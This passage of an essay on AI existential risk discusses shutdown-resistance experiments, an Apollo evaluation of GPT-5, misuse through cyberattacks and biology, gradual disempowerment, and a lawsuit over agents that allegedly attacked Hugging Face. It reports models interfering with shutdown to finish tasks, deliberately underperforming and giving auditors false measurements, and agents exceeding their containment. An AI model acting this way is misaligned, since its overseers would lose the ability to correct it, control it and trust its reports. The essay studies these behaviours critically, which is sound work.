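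Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research tested shutdown more directly in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). In a setup close to the ten-task case, they gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they could finish. Several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, interfered with the shutdown mechanism to complete the task. Some did so even when explicitly told not to, and in some conditions models interfered up to 97% of the time.

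Schlatter and colleagues also varied the wording, so their experiment is a better test of causes than the Hugging Face incident. Resistance depended on how clearly the model was told to allow the shutdown, on whether those instructions appeared in the user's message or in the developer's standing instructions, and on how strongly the wording suggested the model's survival was at stake. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment and argued that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When the two researchers told the models that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the models they tested complied.

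Confusion about priorities probably explains much of the interference. This is also a version of the convergence argument, because the models that interfered were putting an assigned task ahead of the off switch. It is harder to explain the effect of survival language this way, since telling a model that it will never run again does not change how many problems are left. Perhaps the model was continuing a familiar kind of story from its training text, in which characters threatened with death fight back. It would then have kept the computer on without a goal of its own or a good instrumental reason.

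Apollo Research has more direct evidence that assigned goals matter. In its *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes deliberately underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal, and sometimes gave auditors false measurements. The goals testers wrote into its instructions significantly influenced its deceptive behaviour.

### Boudry's objection

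Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks that people who fear AI takeover are projecting the drives of evolved creatures onto machines. He says an animal's goals are drives that it cannot bargain away, tied to a sense of self and a deep impulse to stay alive, whereas a machine's goals are "myopic, narrow, circumscribed" targets that depend on context. He makes the same distinction about deception. A moth with deceptive markings on its wings understands nothing, but its genes spread when the deception works. Once a language model is in use, nothing about its future depends on whether it fools anyone, so Boudry thinks it only appears to deceive.

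This is a strong objection to one argument for AI risk. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, has argued that competition will subject AIs to natural selection and make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development looks more like dog breeding, in which people decide which animals reproduce and can select for docility. Even fierce competition need not produce ruthless machines if customers prefer obedient ones. But they explicitly put instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper, and the shutdown calculation does not depend on evolution, so a thoroughly domesticated agent could still score 9 by staying on.

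Whether a system is "myopic", as Boudry puts it, does affect the calculation. If a system's goal ends with the current answer, later tasks are worth nothing to it and it has no reason to prevent a shutdown. This is a fair description of a chatbot, and it supports Boudry's claim that an AI nobody is using will just sit there. It is less true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, many of which ran for days. One of them, with its budget running down, handed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and more time. A reader made a similar point in reply to Boudry's essay, saying that agents pursue goals over longer and longer periods.

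Boudry also borrows a point from Eric Drexler, a longtime writer on advanced technology. Many AI systems are loose collections of models that do short-lived jobs, so there may be no lasting, unified entity to have ambitions. This is a good reason to doubt stories about a single scheming superintelligence. But the 700 agents fit Drexler's description rather well, and they still divided up the work without a unified self.

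Boudry's argument removes any reason to expect a machine that craves dominance, holds a grudge or values its survival for its own sake. It does not refute the claim that a capable system with a long-range assigned goal can have reason to get around the people in its way. A theory of purpose cannot settle how often engineers will build such systems, or whether they can reliably add a goal of stopping on request. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, arguing that a virus "may not 'want' to kill you" but can still do great damage.

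## Danger that comes through human use

Step 4 of the argument is that the danger lies in what people do with AI. In his second conversation with Ilia Delio, Deacon mostly talked about something more ordinary than a terrorist or a dictator with a powerful tool.

### Narcissus, dependence and queen bees

Narcissus harms only himself when he falls in love with his reflection, which he takes for another person. Deacon, who told the story on Hunger for Wholeness, said the image is only the "totally superficial surface" of a living being. People who become too fascinated with AI might likewise forget that it is a reflection. Deacon doesn't want them to give up AI. He pointed out that people use mirrors every day to look after their bodies without confusing the reflection with the body.

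Some people have already made a mistake like this. *Machine without a ghost*, an article from the Ethics Centre in Australia, tells the story of Sewell Setzer III, an American teenager who spent months in increasingly obsessive conversation with a chatbot whose messages professed love for him. He took his own life in early 2024. His parents blame Character.AI, the company behind the chatbot.

Deacon is more optimistic about dependence on technology. He begins the book he is now writing with Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates worries that writing will make people stupid because they will no longer have to remember things. Deacon thinks Socrates was right about the loss, and that people then probably knew more about finding food and shelter than people do now. But we know what Socrates and Newton thought because somebody wrote it down. Few people now remember their relatives' phone numbers,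 and they are "bereft" when their phones stop working. Yet the same build-up of technology made possible the James Webb Space Telescope, which Deacon guesses drew on millions of minds. He thinks people hand over tasks because of the "natural laziness of life", and he sees this happening with AI too.

Deacon's "queen bees" come from his interest in how individuals merge into larger wholes. A worker bee gives up reproducing so that the queen can reproduce, and dies defending the hive. Deacon would prefer a human future closer to organisms whose cells sometimes join together and sometimes live alone. He thinks people cooperate more readily when they have something to spare, so if much of the world stays too poor for that, power will go to totalitarian rulers, big corporations and "those with money and influence". He attributes this to poverty and did not say how AI would help the queen bees.

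A ruler who used AI to spy on the population would be misusing it deliberately. But people who forget phone numbers because their phones store them aren't misusing the phones, and a lonely person who falls in love with a chatbot means no harm.

### Blaming the users

Deacon only hints that the danger comes from human users, but Inman Harvey, a researcher in artificial life, says so outright. In *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, Harvey (2024) argues that researchers have overwhelmingly built AI as tools for people to use, with no agency or motivations of their own. He concludes that the risks behind fears of robots taking over "may be blamed exclusively on human users", since "the robots could not care less". In *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do*, from the University of the Arts Helsinki, Schlienger similarly traces AI's harms to sloppy human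 thinking and calls it a "cop-out" to blame the technology.

Harvey's claim that "users" are to blame is more plausible if it also covers the people who build and sell AI. In the Setzer case, the user was the one who died, and his parents blame the company.

His remark about robots not caring is true if Deacon is right, but it is not reassuring, because an indifferent system could still be dangerous. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could wipe out humanity, describes three routes to catastrophe through AI. People might use AI to wage more destructive wars, it might accelerate dangerous science too quickly for governments to respond, or people might lose control of a highly capable system. In the third case, which the review links most directly to extinction, the system might alter the environment in ways that killed everyone "as a result of indifference to human survival".

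### How far misuse could reach

Criminals and governments already use AI to attack computers. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers ran AI agents using software that security professionals had developed to test defences, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. The agents were faster and more thorough than human attackers, but they were easy to detect and exploited no new kinds of weakness. The NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

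Deacon and Harvey could both accept this report, because people chose the targets. In its annual review, the agency judges that AI is highly likely to increase the speed and scale of hostile actors but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally (in the chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat*). But an attacker who starts one of these agents doesn't choose each step it takes, so even deliberate misuse now depends partly on how the agent behaves.

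The November report describes widely available tools, so it is a poor guide to what stronger models can do. A week later, the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which it called "a significant step up in cyber capability" (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). Even so, people can recover from stolen data, and most would survive a long blackout. A cyberattack would probably have to set off something deadlier, such as a nuclear war, to threaten humanity's existence.

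An engineered disease is a more direct route. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

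The people with AI did get further. A larger share of them than of the people without AI completed each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

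Novices gain much more from AI when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The obstacle in the laboratory may therefore have been hands-on skill, which beginners had to learn as they went. A trained biologist already has that skill and can recognize a wrong answer, so a trial with novices may understate how much AI helps the people most able to do harm.

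Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Models have improved greatly since August 2025, and an average can mislead when a single success might start an epidemic. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, and making a virus is much easier than making one that could kill everybody. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not give most beginners a virologist's skills, but it cannot show how much harm misuse could cause at worst.

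### Weapons that want nothing

Nuclear weapons, like asteroids, are dangerous even though they have no goals of their own. Even the philosopher Robert Hanna, who is very skeptical of AI, observes in *The myth of AI* that nuclear and biological weapons are not intelligent, yet their use could kill everyone. People disagree about whether a nuclear war would leave enough survivors to rebuild, but nobody argues that the weapons are safe because they have no goals. The claim that AI has no goals therefore does not imply that it poses no existential threat.

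Hanna's worry is close to Deacon's. Hanna fears that people who believe in intelligent computers will want to put them in charge of weapons, which would endanger everyone.

Nuclear weapons are still compatible with step 4, because people build them and decide to launch them, but those people need not intend a catastrophe. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. If his superiors had launched missiles in response, humans would have made that decision because of a false alarm.

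### Gradual disempowerment

Humanity could also lose control of its future without a weapon, a hostile machine or a malicious user. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins by noting that economies, cultures and governments currently serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to do the work. The paper argues that this need for human workers matters more than it seems, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

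Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most jobs. Companies that keep their human staff lose business to those that replace them, so even reluctant owners have reason to switch. Wages now make up about 60% of the American economy. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Governments come to depend on taxing AI profits instead of workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government with automated police and soldiers also has less to fear from a revolt, or from officers who refuse orders.

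If the state applies the obvious remedy of taxing the machines and giving people the money, people will depend on a state that no longer depends on them, which gives it leverage over them. At the extreme, people cannot afford land, energy or food even though the economy is growing quickly by the usual measures. All this could happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. *Instrumental succession*, an article on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, likewise warns against assuming that AI will behave like a living organism, so neither account requires Deacon to be wrong about machines.

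This might not happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Retired people are another reason for doubt, since they do little paid work but still have a great deal of political influence in most democracies. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that institutions staffed by other people protect pensioners, and that nobody knows how well those institutions would protect people if machines ran them. That seems right, but it makes their argument more a warning about an untested situation than a forecast. The step from losing influence to losing everything is the least certain part of the argument.

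Deacon's account of dependence begins in much the same way, with people saying "Okay, do it for me" because it is easier. In his favourite examples, however, the dependence is mutual. He says that people who give up some of their abilities come to need each other and must work together to keep the phone towers running. His biological example is haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, in which four units work better together than one would alone. If machines could do everybody's work, people would need the machines, but the machines' owners would not need other people. A corporation or dictator with enough AI might not need workers, unlike a queen bee.

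Gradual disempowerment is therefore a problem for the narrow reading of step 4, in which the danger comes only from deliberate misuse and foolish reliance. A company that automates to avoid bankruptcy is doing neither. The problem would remain even if premise 3 were correct and a machine without goals of its own could never itself be the source of a threat.

### Blame and cause

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows why it helps to separate who is to blame for a harm from what caused it. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking unfair competition law. He alleges that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it, which made the attack by its agents "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According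 to the complaint, OpenAI officials had told his office of more than 80 losses of control during testing (described in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*). That may be a fair complaint, but a challenge already identified by every major lab makes the attack sound more foreseeable.

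*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." Harvey and Schlienger would presumably agree. But Bonta also said that OpenAI failed to contain its models, and the agents would not have needed containing if they had only done what somebody told them to do. No one at OpenAI is alleged to have wanted them to attack Hugging Face.

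A camper who leaves a fire burning can be entirely to blame for the forest that burns down, even though the camper didn't intend it and fire has no intentions. Firefighters still have to study wind and dry grass, because knowing whom to blame doesn't tell them where the fire will go next. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues that worries about AI autonomy and existential risk continue an old habit of shifting human responsibility onto artifacts, and discusses legends such as the Golem, a clay servant brought to life to protect a community. It may be right about the habit, but the Golem's maker could accept full responsibility and still need to know how to stop it.

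The right remedy depends on the cause. Rules on users, such as a ban on reselling model access to criminals, could reduce the attacks that the NCSC described. They would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened while the developer was running its own test. Duties on developers fit that case better, and California is asking the court to impose penalties and make OpenAI change its practices. However, a duty to use adequate safeguards works only if somebody knows which safeguards are adequate. Finding out takes research on how AI systems behave, including whether they get around restrictions in pursuit of an assigned goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. Neglecting this research on the grounds that people are to blame would make another accident more likely.

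None of this would be enough to stop gradual disempowerment, which could happen even with law-abiding users, careful developers and machines that follow instructions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting how much AI systems gain, and strengthening human control over institutions, but they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Deacon suggests making sure that most of the world has enough to live on and a little to spare, which might restrain the queen bees while they still need workers.
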